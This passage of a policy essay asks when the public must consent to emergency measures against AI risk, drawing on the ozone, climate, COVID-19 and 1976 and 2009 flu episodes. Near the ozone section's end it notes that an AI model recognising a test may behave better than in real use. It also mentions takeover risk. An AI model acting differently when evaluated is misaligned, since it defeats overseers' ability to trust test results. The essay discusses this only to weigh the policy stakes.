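The record of emergency powers justifies the worry. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Lawful emergencies can also last too long. According to *Permanent Emergency*, controls in the United States have weakened so much that presidents renew emergencies routinely, Congress does little to constrain them, and judges defer to them. But these are mostly failures of officials to restrain other officials, and they do not show that an informed public makes matters worse. During the first months of COVID-19, courts and legislatures in many countries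 did constrain their governments.

Leicht's example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is closer to what the critics fear. Leicht thinks laws made late or in reaction often give the executive more power. A public that is frightened but not informed may well accept such a law. But if people know what evidence justified a measure, they can notice when that evidence no longer holds and demand that the measure end.

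Another worry is that nobody can predict what the public will want once it is roused. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people working on AI safety have historically feared that concern about ordinary issues, such as jobs and surveillance, would draw attention away from extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) describes colleagues who treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one could awaken. Grace disagrees and thinks that getting the public involved "is not very dangerous".

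Two other claims in Grace's November post support that conclusion. Grace considers the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little, and expects badly designed rules mostly to cause unintended slowing. Grace also thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. Grace compares refusing a halt for fear that it would never end to being on fire and refusing to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. If both claims are right, a public that overreacts would cause a delay that does little harm.

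This reasoning covers only a public that wants too much caution. An alarmed public could also demand that its country win a race with China, or turn against the people giving the warnings. Johnston's backlash followed a widely shared resignation over AI risk, so attention brought organised hostility as well as concern. Grace still seems right on balance, because keeping the discussion among insiders would not have prevented that hostility and would have made the accusation of a hidden agenda easier to believe.

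The objection that there is too little time is harder to answer. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" that AI will take over within six months to a year. Waiting for the public to absorb the evidence and approve each measure could easily take that long. Leicht would rather Congress passed a minimal law soon than a better one later. Kornbluh wants a statute with specific duties, firm deadlines and default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline, like the one Congress passed for hazardous waste. Both proposals would have the public's representatives consent to a law before the emergency, instead of having the public approve each measure during it.

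### An act, a rule or an institution

Consent to a specific act is the most demanding kind. The public would look at the evidence against a particular model and approve or refuse its shutdown. Under the earlier inequality, the recognition lag R and the decision time D would both have to fit into the time before serious harm. That rules out this kind of consent for fast measures but leaves it feasible for slow ones, such as a year-long national halt to training.

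People can agree to a rule for emergencies long before there is a test result to show them. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes constitutional provisions that specify who can declare an emergency, under which conditions, who has to approve it, and who then gets which special powers. Non-experts can have sensible opinions on all of these. Agreeing to a rule in advance also saves more time than the earlier table suggested. Even with a law in place, the table allowed seven months for the public to accept the finding and one month to act. If the public has already agreed to the rule, officials don't need to wait for the public to accept each finding, so only the one month to act remains.

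Abiri and Guidi similarly argue for a "pandemic constitution", because judges who lacked recent precedents reacted incoherently to COVID-19 restrictions. But as Locke saw, any rule is limited because legislators cannot foresee everything.

A rule can also commit a government to consult people later. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks arrangements from level 0, where an authority decides alone, to level 5, where democratic processes also control when and how they are used. At level 4, the authority promises in advance that a binding process, such as a citizens' assembly, will start automatically when a set condition is met. The paper warns that such a process could bind everyone to a bad decision if the participants are uninformed.

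When the public consents to an institution, it approves a body with a mandate and lets it use its judgement in unforeseen cases, much as Lippmann would have wished. This kind of consent is the easiest to obtain and to abuse, because people agree to trust officials without knowing what their future reasons will be. It needs Locke's remedy, a working power to dismiss those officials, and the public cannot use that power well unless it eventually sees their reasons.

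The argument from coercion therefore requires consent to a rule and to the institution that applies it, but not to each act. In the hospital case, citizens would have agreed beforehand that a proven ability to break into hospital networks is enough to block a model's release. The regulator could block the model the day after the test and publish its reasons. The block would lapse after, say, 60 days unless the legislature had seen the evidence and voted to extend it.

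## Why did the public recognise ozone depletion sooner than climate change?

A legislature is unlikely to pass such a rule unless many voters already take the danger seriously. Americans took ozone depletion seriously much sooner than climate change, though in both cases scientists warned that invisible gases from everyday life would cause harm decades later, and the industries responsible disputed it. Within about a year of the first warning about ozone, Americans began to give up the spray cans that released the gases. They are still divided on climate change 47 years after an expert panel told the US government to expect substantial warming.

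### Spray cans, 1974–1979

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were stable enough to drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart. The freed chlorine would then destroy ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet rays. According to Resources for the Future's *Aerosol sprays*, an account from the time, Molina and Rowland expected the ozone layer to lose 7–13% within 15 years.

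Ozone was already a political issue in the United States because of an earlier dispute over supersonic airliners (*The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*). In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans and stressed the risk of skin cancer (Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, 1975). In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest aerosol manufacturer, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays (NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*).

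Shoppers also began buying fewer CFC aerosols before the federal government banned them. Worldwide use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% from 1974 to 1975, and all of that fall was in the United States. Resources for the Future attributed it to bad publicity. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reported that CFC releases from aerosols dropped from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41% before any federal ban. Manufacturers such as Johnson Wax caused some of this decline, so the figures overstate the effect of shoppers' own choices.

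When the National Academy of Sciences reported on CFCs in September 1976, nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The academy estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a range of 2–20%. Past releases should already have destroyed about 0.5%, but ozone levels naturally vary by 5% in either direction, so no instrument could have detected the loss. The academy thought some regulation would almost certainly become necessary, but that the government could safely wait two years for better measurements. Federal agencies still began announcing a phase-out within a month. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978, and interstate shipments ended the following April.

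### The Antarctic hole, 1983–1985

The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foams, and by the 1980s world production of CFCs was rising again. In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone above their Halley station was falling every southern spring to about 40% below its 1960s level.

A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, and a popular story holds that it missed the loss because its computers automatically discarded very low readings. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator on ozone, repeated the story to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Two NASA scientists say the story is wrong in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). The software flagged low readings as unreliable but kept them, and the team noticed the large number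 of flags within hours of processing the October 1983 data in mid-1984.

The team then needed a ground measurement to check the satellite data against. The South Pole station was reporting a normal amount of ozone, roughly twice what the satellite showed. This made the satellite look faulty, but the station's operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. Halley's readings would have confirmed the satellite's, but the British had not sent them to the world data centre. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm Halley's low values, but the letter went to a facility that did not handle the satellite data. Correct readings from the South Pole arrived a year later, and in December 1984 the team submitted its results to a conference scheduled for the following August. Farman's group published before the conference took place.

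The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, blames poor communication between groups of researchers more than overconfidence in software. That seems right, and it means nobody had to hide anything to cause the delay. One wrong reading from a trusted station was enough to hold up a correct one for months.

Rowland borrowed one of the satellite maps and gave it to the New York Times, which printed it on 7 November 1985 in an article that called the ozone loss a "hole". Similar false-colour maps soon appeared in magazines around the world.

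### What the treaty's signatories did not know

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of CFCs, in September 1987. Much of the case against CFCs was still unproved, even after the discovery of the ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes that discovery as having spurred the treaty on, and it probably did add urgency.

The basic chemistry was well supported. However, as Benedick told the Senate, thirty years of measurements had found no statistically meaningful loss of ozone outside the polar regions, and the models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet radiation showed a decrease. Most scientists treated the Antarctic hole as an anomaly because it did not fit the models. In late 1985, unusual air currents and the solar cycle were still credible rival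 explanations for it.

An expedition that would settle what caused the ozone hole was flying over Antarctica while the negotiators met in Montreal. Its first results came out about two weeks after they signed the protocol. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs and related chemicals were causing the hole, and that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

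American law also allowed regulation without proof of harm. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. Unlike "imminent" or "immediate" in the AI proposals, this wording let officials act on a forecast of distant harm. Elected representatives accepted it ten years before the treaty, before anyone had observed the ozone hole.

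### Climate, 1958–2026

The chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, in 1958. The concentration has since risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420 (Kalau, 2026, *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*). In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the concentration would warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C.

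Few people outside science paid attention to climate change until the summer of 1988. That June, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. The United States was having a heatwave and drought at the time, and Ungar (1992) argues in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* that the weather caused a public scare that scientists' warnings alone had not. Interest declined once the extreme weather had passed.

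Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) the same year. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human emissions would cause additional warming, but expected to need a decade or more to detect the effect unequivocally. In its second, in 1995, it concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate.

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* follows American opinion from there:

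| Share of Americans who | Earlier | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blame human activity for warming: Democrats | 72% (2001) | 90% |
| Blame human activity for warming: independents | 59% (2001) | 65% |
| Blame human activity for warming: Republicans | 52% (2001) | 28% |
| Expect a threat to their way of life in their lifetime | 25% (1997) | 45% |
| Worry "a great deal" | 25% (2011) | 44% |

Whether most Americans now attribute climate change to humans depends on how pollsters ask. Gallup offers a choice between human and natural causes, and 64% choose human. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Yale and George Mason universities, found 59%. The Pew Research Center also lets people answer that there is no evidence of warming, and found 48%, which has hardly changed in a decade (NCSE, *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate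 change*, 2026).

Many people also underestimate how much scientists agree. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite studies in which 90–100% of climate scientists were convinced that humans are warming the planet. Only 54% of Americans know that most scientists think warming is happening at all, and 25% believe scientists disagree a lot about whether it is.

### How long were the lags?

Neither the start nor the end of the recognition lag has an obvious date here, so several estimates are possible.

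| Danger | Experts recognise it | Sign that the public does | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in spray cans | Hypothesis, 1974 | US use falls, 1975; federal ban begins, 1978 | 1–4 years |
| Antarctic ozone hole | Discovery, 1985 | 94% have heard of ozone thinning, 1992 | At most 7 years |
| Human-caused warming | Forecast, 1979; finding of human influence, 1995 | Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans blame human activity, 2001 | At most 22 years from the forecast, or 6 from the finding |
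| Warming as a threat to oneself | Forecast, 1979 | None yet: 45% in 2026 | 47 years so far |

The 94% figure comes from a poll cited in Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article, and people can hear of a danger without believing in it. Falling sales are also indirect evidence, since some people may have bought a pump spray because it was cheaper. The table also covers only Americans. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious about regulating aerosols in 1976, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "Rich man's problem".

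The public recognised ozone depletion much sooner after the first forecasts than it did climate change. But counting from when scientists were confident that they had detected a human effect, Americans accepted the cause of global warming about as quickly as they heard about the ozone hole. The two cases differed more afterwards, because Republican agreement about the cause of warming fell by almost half and most Americans never came to see climate change as a threat to themselves.

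### A good indicator that did not settle the argument

The Keeling curve has nearly everything one could want in a public indicator of danger. It is a single, accurate line that the Scripps Institution of Oceanography keeps up to date online (Monroe, in *The Keeling Curve*). Carbon dioxide levels kept rising between 2001 and 2026, but the share of Republicans who blamed human activity for warming fell from 52% to 28%.

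One reason is that the curve measures carbon dioxide, a cause of the harm. A person can accept every reading and still deny that carbon dioxide matters much. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ozone Depletion's Lessons for Global Warming* argued that scientists poorly understood the relationship between carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and temperature. The curve cannot be used to rebut that objection because it doesn't show temperatures. Most people also have little sense of what 420 parts per million means.

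The ozone maps showed damage that had already happened, so they were more persuasive but came late. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, and then the ozone collapsed. Someone tracking chlorine in 1975 would have had years of warning while ozone still looked normal, but would have had to trust a theory about what the chlorine meant. Designers of AI indicators face a similar choice between measuring capabilities early and waiting to measure harm.

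People may respond more readily to what they experience. A single warm winter is much weaker evidence of climate change than the Keeling curve, but in 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans thought the winter had been unusually warm, the share who worried a great deal about climate change was at least five percentage points higher than a year earlier.

### The shield and the greenhouse

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar thinks popular culture made the difference. *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) starts from the premise that most people remain ignorant of most science, and argues that they learned something about ozone depletion because it fitted easy metaphors and seemed to pose an immediate, concrete risk. People can picture a shield with a hole that lets in dangerous rays without knowing any chemistry, and anyone who has had sunburn can imagine the consequences. Ungar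 thinks climate change lacked both advantages.

The "hole" cannot explain the public's first reaction, because it entered the newspapers in 1985, ten years after sales of spray cans began to fall. But the rest of the imagery was already in use in the 1970s. The petition of 1974 was about skin cancer, and in 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) was referring to the "ozone shield". Ungar's explanation therefore still accounts for the fall in spray can sales, provided it does not depend on the hole.

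It is harder to explain why the public was slower to recognise climate change, which had the greenhouse as a metaphor and drew attention during the frightening summer of 1988. But a greenhouse is a pleasant place, and the metaphor does not suggest an injury. The scare also faded before governments had agreed on anything, whereas the ozone treaty came less than two years after the first map appeared in the New York Times.

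The ozone hole was salient, but familiar images did not give people an accurate understanding of it. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reports that eight out of ten Spaniards think the ozone hole is the key physical cause of climate change, which it is not. *Wolf!*, an editorial by Brooks, describes people who discuss the hole on aeroplanes and in back yards but wonder what the fuss is about. The public could support a good treaty without understanding the reasons for it well, which should worry anyone who thinks consent must be informed.

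### Who had to give something up

CFCs allow a fairly clean test of how much cost mattered, because some of their uses were cheap to replace and others were not. CPSC reported an estimate that the aerosol industry would lose $169–267 million a year for four years, but that consumers might save $58–240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs typically cost 8–19 cents less. Aerosols accounted for about 60% of American CFC emissions, and regulators ended most of those within five years of the first warning. Most of the rest came from uses such as refrigerators and air conditioners, where replacements were harder to find, and the United States did not restrict those uses until after the Montreal Protocol. The science and the public were the same in both cases, so cost must have had a lot to do with the difference in speed.

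Cost explains beliefs about climate change less well. Solar panels were about 400 times as expensive in 1975 as they are now, according to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. If people had rejected climate science mainly because of the cost of acting on it, cheaper clean energy should have brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. But in a decade of Pew polls on whether the federal government should do more about climate change, the gap between the parties has never been less than 51 points. In 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more action (Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026)). China installs more renewable capacity than the rest of the world combined, so cheap substitutes seem to get people to act whether or not they also bring agreement.

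### Doubt and party loyalty

Companies and think tanks organised doubt about ozone as well. During the aerosol dispute, the trade magazine *Perfumer & Flavorist* calculated that American sprays would deplete ozone by just over 0.1% at most, and compared this to moving eight miles closer to the equator. The comparison made the risk unusually legible, but it relied on models that the magazine itself called uncertain, and ozone losses later turned out worse than the models had predicted. Near the end of the treaty negotiations, some officials in the Reagan administration proposed that people protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The Heritage Foundation's *Ozone* (2007) still called ozone depletion an exaggerated threat.

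Doubts about the science did not prevent the Montreal Protocol, partly because American industry stopped opposing international controls. An alliance of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted them in September 1986, though European manufacturers held out longer. Scientists also established the cause of the ozone hole less than three years after Farman's paper. Climate scientists needed much longer to separate human influence from natural variation, which gave their opponents more time to cast doubt.

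*Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap, 2000) studied what American conservative think tanks published about climate change and found three main claims: the evidence was weak or wrong, warming would be beneficial, and policies against it would do more harm than good. Someone could make all three claims while accepting the Keeling curve, which records the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide.

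Benedick also blames some environmentalists. In a 2001 address to physicists, he recalled magazine covers from around 1988 that showed the Empire State Building partly under water. When ordinary summers followed, he said, campaigners lost credibility. Benedick had insisted that the American delegation never exaggerate during the ozone talks, so he was partly defending his own approach. But his account fits the fading interest that Ungar describes.

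Partisan cues look like the best explanation for why Democrats and Republicans diverged on climate change after 2001. Organised doubt does not explain why Democrats became more convinced over those years. Both parties' voters could hear the same arguments, so it must have mattered whom they trusted. A Republican president endorsed the ozone treaty and the Senate ratified it unanimously, whereas President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world" (Heatmap). Polls alone cannot establish whether politicians led their voters or followed them. Partisan cues are also a poor explanation for why the public was slow to recognise climate change at first, because in 2001 most Republicans still agreed that humans were to blame.

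### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers. Five companies made all the bulk CFCs in the United States, and a handful make frontier models. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career in climate work, contrasts these few producers with the billions of emitters behind climate change. Second Thoughts adds that many people in the AI industry admit the danger, while for a long time few people in the fossil fuel industry did. But American CFC producers went further and accepted binding international controls.

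The sacrifices needed to act on AI look more like those in the climate case, and may be greater. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, and the climate worker points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. But the sacrifices depend on the measure. Someone who loses access to one model can usually switch to a rival model, much as shoppers switched to pump sprays. A halt to all frontier training would leave no substitute for the better models it delayed. If the CFC experience is a guide, the public will accept the shutdown of a single model far more readily than a general halt.

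AI could divide people by party, as climate change did. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay prompted by the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, urged safety researchers to persuade people with humility before opinions hardened. At the time, public beliefs about AI risk were weak and did not follow party lines. The organised backlash that Johnston describes suggests this may not last.

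Ungar suggested in 1992 that scares could also matter for new technologies. The climate worker is sceptical, because neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to anything like a proportionate response. According to the essay, the Hugging Face break-in followed the same pattern. People were shocked at first, then heard the reply that it had been a test with the safeguards off, and then attention moved to other news. The essay concludes that a crisis needs a broad movement to sustain the pressure afterwards. Spray cans are a partial exception, since people changed what they bought without a disaster, though they only had to pick a different can.

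The most obvious difference between ozone depletion and AI is speed. Thirteen years passed between the CFC hypothesis and the treaty. Even the shortest lag in the table, about a year, would be too long if Christiano is right that AI might take over within six months to a year. The National Academy of Sciences could also calculate that a two-year delay in halving emissions would never change the loss of ozone by more than one-sixth of one percentage point. No one can produce a comparable figure for a two-year delay in restricting AI, so waiting for better measurements is much riskier.

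Independent evidence may also be harder to get for AI than it was for ozone. Halley, the South Pole, a Japanese station and a satellite could all measure Antarctic ozone, which is how scientists eventually caught the false reading. For an unreleased AI model, the developer's own tests may be the only evidence, with no independent results to check them against. Industry funding need not be a problem in itself. When the British government stopped funding the Halley team in 1985, the American chemical manufacturers' association paid instead, because it wanted the uncertainty resolved one way or the other. But AI companies control access to their models, a power chemical companies did not have over the atmosphere.

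Finally, an AI model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, whereas ozone does not react to being measured. Critics of climate science could accept the Keeling curve and argue about what it meant. With an equivalent curve for AI, people could reasonably doubt the readings as well.

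## What do pandemics show about acting before the public sees the danger?

The public had only weeks to take in COVID-19, compared with years for ozone depletion. Some people expect AI to leave about as little time, so the early months of 2020 are a useful test of how quickly a warning can reach the public and lead to measures. Acting early also carries a risk. Health authorities did so against influenza in 1976, when the disease never spread, and in 2009, when it proved milder than they had feared.

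### Twelve weeks in 2020

Most of the official dates below come from a timeline the World Health Organization (WHO 2020) published in April 2020. The details from inside China come from the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*. The American polling figures come from Gallup (2020). The British figures come from Ipsos' *Coronavirus* (2020) and *Coronavirus Polling* (2020), The Press and Journal's *Coronavirus poll finds almost three quarters would support quarantine of cities*, and a survey by the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020).

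| Week of | Warnings and evidence | Lockdowns | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December | Wuhan reports a cluster of pneumonia cases; police reprimand a doctor, Li Wenliang, for "false rumours" | | |
| 6 January | China publishes the virus's genetic sequence | | |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | | |
| 20 January | WHO team reports spread between people; WHO's emergency committee cannot agree; British government's scientific advisers first meet | Wuhan, 23 January | |
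| 27 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China | | |
| 3 and 10 February | WHO publishes a response plan | | 36% of Americans worry about exposure; few Britons see a threat to themselves |
| 17 and 24 February | WHO and Chinese experts tour affected cities | | Almost three-quarters of Britons would support quarantining cities |
| 2 March | | | Worry among Americans reaches 60% (2–13 March) |
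| 9 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | Italy, 9 March | |
| 16 March | UK government advises people to keep their distance | | 77% of Britons are worried |
| 23 March | | UK, 23 March | 78% of Britons are concerned for themselves |

The early warnings contradicted each other. On 14 January, WHO stated in a news release that there was no clear evidence of spread between people, while its technical lead told reporters there might have been some spread, mainly within families. The same day, Chinese health officials warned of a major public health event, but in a closed conference call.

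WHO had only one formal alarm at the time, the "public health emergency of international concern". An independent panel later concluded that governments had not understood that this was WHO's "loudest possible alarm" (Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics*, 2021). The panel called February "a lost month" and asked why the declaration had not led to more action (Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*). The name may be part of the reason, since it doesn't sound like the highest level of alarm. "Pandemic", which WHO used six weeks later, frightened people far more but had no legal effect.

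Lack of news was not the problem. In an Ipsos poll of several countries in February, 86% of people had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the virus, and 42% thought it a high or very high threat to the world, as World Economic Forum's *This is what people really think about the threat of COVID-19 coronavirus* (2020) reported. They just didn't expect it to reach them. Counting from WHO's declaration, the recognition lag was about five or six weeks in the United States and at most seven in Britain. (The British polls asked different questions, so they give only a rough trend.)

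People who had begun to worry did not necessarily understand the danger. In mid-March, Americans put their chance of dying if infected at 14% on average, more than ten times the common estimates, according to *Know your epidemic, know your response*. Almost a quarter of them put it at zero.

### Three doublings

An official briefing from the first wave, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published, shows why the danger was so easy to miss. London had 800 intensive care beds, and COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them. The number of patients was doubling every five to six days. If N₀ is the number of patients now and d is the doubling time in days, the number after t days is

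N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

With 800 beds, 100 patients and a doubling time of five days, London would have 200 patients on day 5, 400 on day 10 and 800 on day 15, when the beds would run out. On day 10, half the beds would still be free. Opening another 800 beds would delay the shortage by only five days, because the number of patients would double again in that time.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, d. If cases doubled every three days, the beds would fill in nine days. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues revised their estimate of the growth rate over the weekend of 14–15 March. A blog post by julesandjames (2023) explains that shortening the estimated doubling time from five days to three made the problem much more urgent, but disputes Vallance's claim that the advisers then called for strict action. A week's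 delay multiplies cases by about 2.6 if they double every five days, and by about 5 if they double every three.

According to the same briefing, the advisers expected to need two to three weeks to learn whether the existing measures were working, but the beds would be full in 15 days. Waiting for good evidence would therefore have used up the time available to act on it.

AI abilities can also grow exponentially, though more slowly than infections in a pandemic. If the cyber tasks that models can finish alone keep doubling in length every few months, then even if today's models look harmless, it will take only three doublings for models to manage an attack eight times as long as anything they can manage now.

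### What delay cost in Britain

The former judge Heather Hallett, who led the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025. All four knew that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, but they did not speed up their preparations in February 2020.

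The experts were late as well. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. The chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment (Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*). The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes the delay partly to a shortage of tests.

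Hallett's best-known figure is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty of this estimate by saying that modelling had "established" it. The summary also misdescribed the comparison, because the model had brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing, which rested on all the evidence. The figure is still the best available guide to how many deaths the delay caused. The dispute also shows how easily a public summary of an 800-page report can leave out the uncertainty in an estimate.

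Delay also led to a harsher measure. Hallett thinks that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary. Officials who delay out of respect for people's freedom may therefore end up restricting it more.

Rishi Sunak, then the finance minister, told the inquiry that ministers were advised not to act "too early", to preserve public confidence (The Independent's *Ministers were warned not to bring in Covid interventions ‘too early’*). But around the end of February, more than three weeks before the lockdown, almost three-quarters of Britons said they would support quarantining cities. Some were probably thinking of cities other than their own, but the poll still suggests that people can accept a drastic measure before they feel personally threatened, and that ministers underestimated the public's willingness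 to do so.

Some statisticians think the inquiry's view of the lockdowns is too favourable. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue that British authorities overstated the risk from the virus and understated the risk from the response. They subtract recorded deaths from a forecast of 500,000, which leaves at most about 300,000 lives saved, or 3 million years of life at ten years per person. They estimate that the response cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost economic activity. That is about £330,000 per year of life saved, more than ten times what the National Health Service will normally pay for a treatment that adds a year of life.

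That calculation probably overstates the cost of the lockdowns, because frightened people would have stopped travelling and spending anyway. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage would have happened under any response. But they are right that the government said much less about the costs than about the virus, and people need to know both before they can consent.

Their complaint about public messaging is stronger. On 22 March 2020 the government's behavioural advisers noted that many people did not feel threatened, perhaps because few people of their age were dying. They recommended raising the sense of personal threat among the "complacent" through "hard hitting emotional messaging". Yet many of these people had judged their own risk about right. The government could honestly have asked them to stay at home to protect older people and the hospitals. Someone who stays at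 home out of exaggerated fear for themselves has not agreed to do it for others, and may feel cheated on learning the real figures.

### 2009: an alert that measured spread

In June 2009 WHO moved to phase 6, the top of its pandemic scale, for a new H1N1 influenza virus known as swine flu. WHO set the phase by how far a virus had spread between regions of the world, regardless of how ill it made people, so a mild virus could reach phase 6 as easily as a deadly one.

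This virus turned out to be fairly mild. It killed an estimated 105,700 to 395,600 people, about as many as a mild influenza season, although the victims were younger and so lost more years of life (CIDRAP News' *Fineberg*). Millions of doses of vaccine went unused. Critics accused WHO of removing severity from its pandemic guidelines in April 2009, just before the outbreak became news, an accusation WHO denied (Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010)). Some also alleged that it had exaggerated the danger to enrich vaccine companies.

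WHO commissioned a review by experts from 24 countries, led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (CIDRAP News, 2011) reports that the review committee rejected the charge that WHO had overstated the threat. According to a news summary by KFF, a health policy organisation, the committee found no evidence of malfeasance but did find that the lack of a consistent measure of severity had caused confusion. The Associated Press (2011) reported that it also criticised WHO for its "needlessly complex" phases, for keeping the members of its emergency committee secret, and for not properly managing the conflicts of interest of members with ties to drug companies.

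WHO seems to have been innocent of the worst charge, but its secrecy made the charge hard to rebut. People have some reason to suspect the advisers behind an emergency declaration if they can't find out who those advisers are or who pays them. The same would apply to AI evaluators whose names or funding were hidden.

AI companies could also repeat the mistake about severity. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, not on how much harm follows, much as phase 6 was based on where a virus had spread, not on how severe it was. If a model crosses the top threshold and little harm follows, the public may conclude that the developer raised a false alarm, even if the test result was correct.

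### 1976: a vaccine without an epidemic

In February 1976 American laboratories found an unfamiliar influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed that it had spread among more than 200 recruits. Investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider's account of what happened next. David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time and had recommended vaccinating the whole country, so the article is partly a defence of his own decision.

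Officials had little time because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next winter's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and if they did so, they could not restart production for months. According to a memo of 13 March, the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of the advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine but store it. President Gerald Ford accepted the CDC's plan to offer it to everyone.

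The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in vaccinated people. According to government figures quoted in *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, vaccination caused about one additional case per 100,000 people, which comes to some 450 cases. An epidemic would have made that risk well worth taking, but the virus had not reappeared. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

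Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes the result as "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". It is hard to say how much of Americans' later reluctance goes back to 1976, but in 2009 the government still felt it had to explain the episode while promoting a new swine flu vaccine.

The government had decided on the vaccination program openly. A New York Times reporter covered the advisory committee's sessions, and four committees of Congress examined the plan. People still came to believe that politics was behind it. Sencer and Millar blame the president's prominence, including the photographs of him being vaccinated, and the lack of regular briefings by scientists. Newspapers reported the cost as $1.9 billion when it was $137 million. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits, which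 sounded like an admission that something was wrong with the vaccine.
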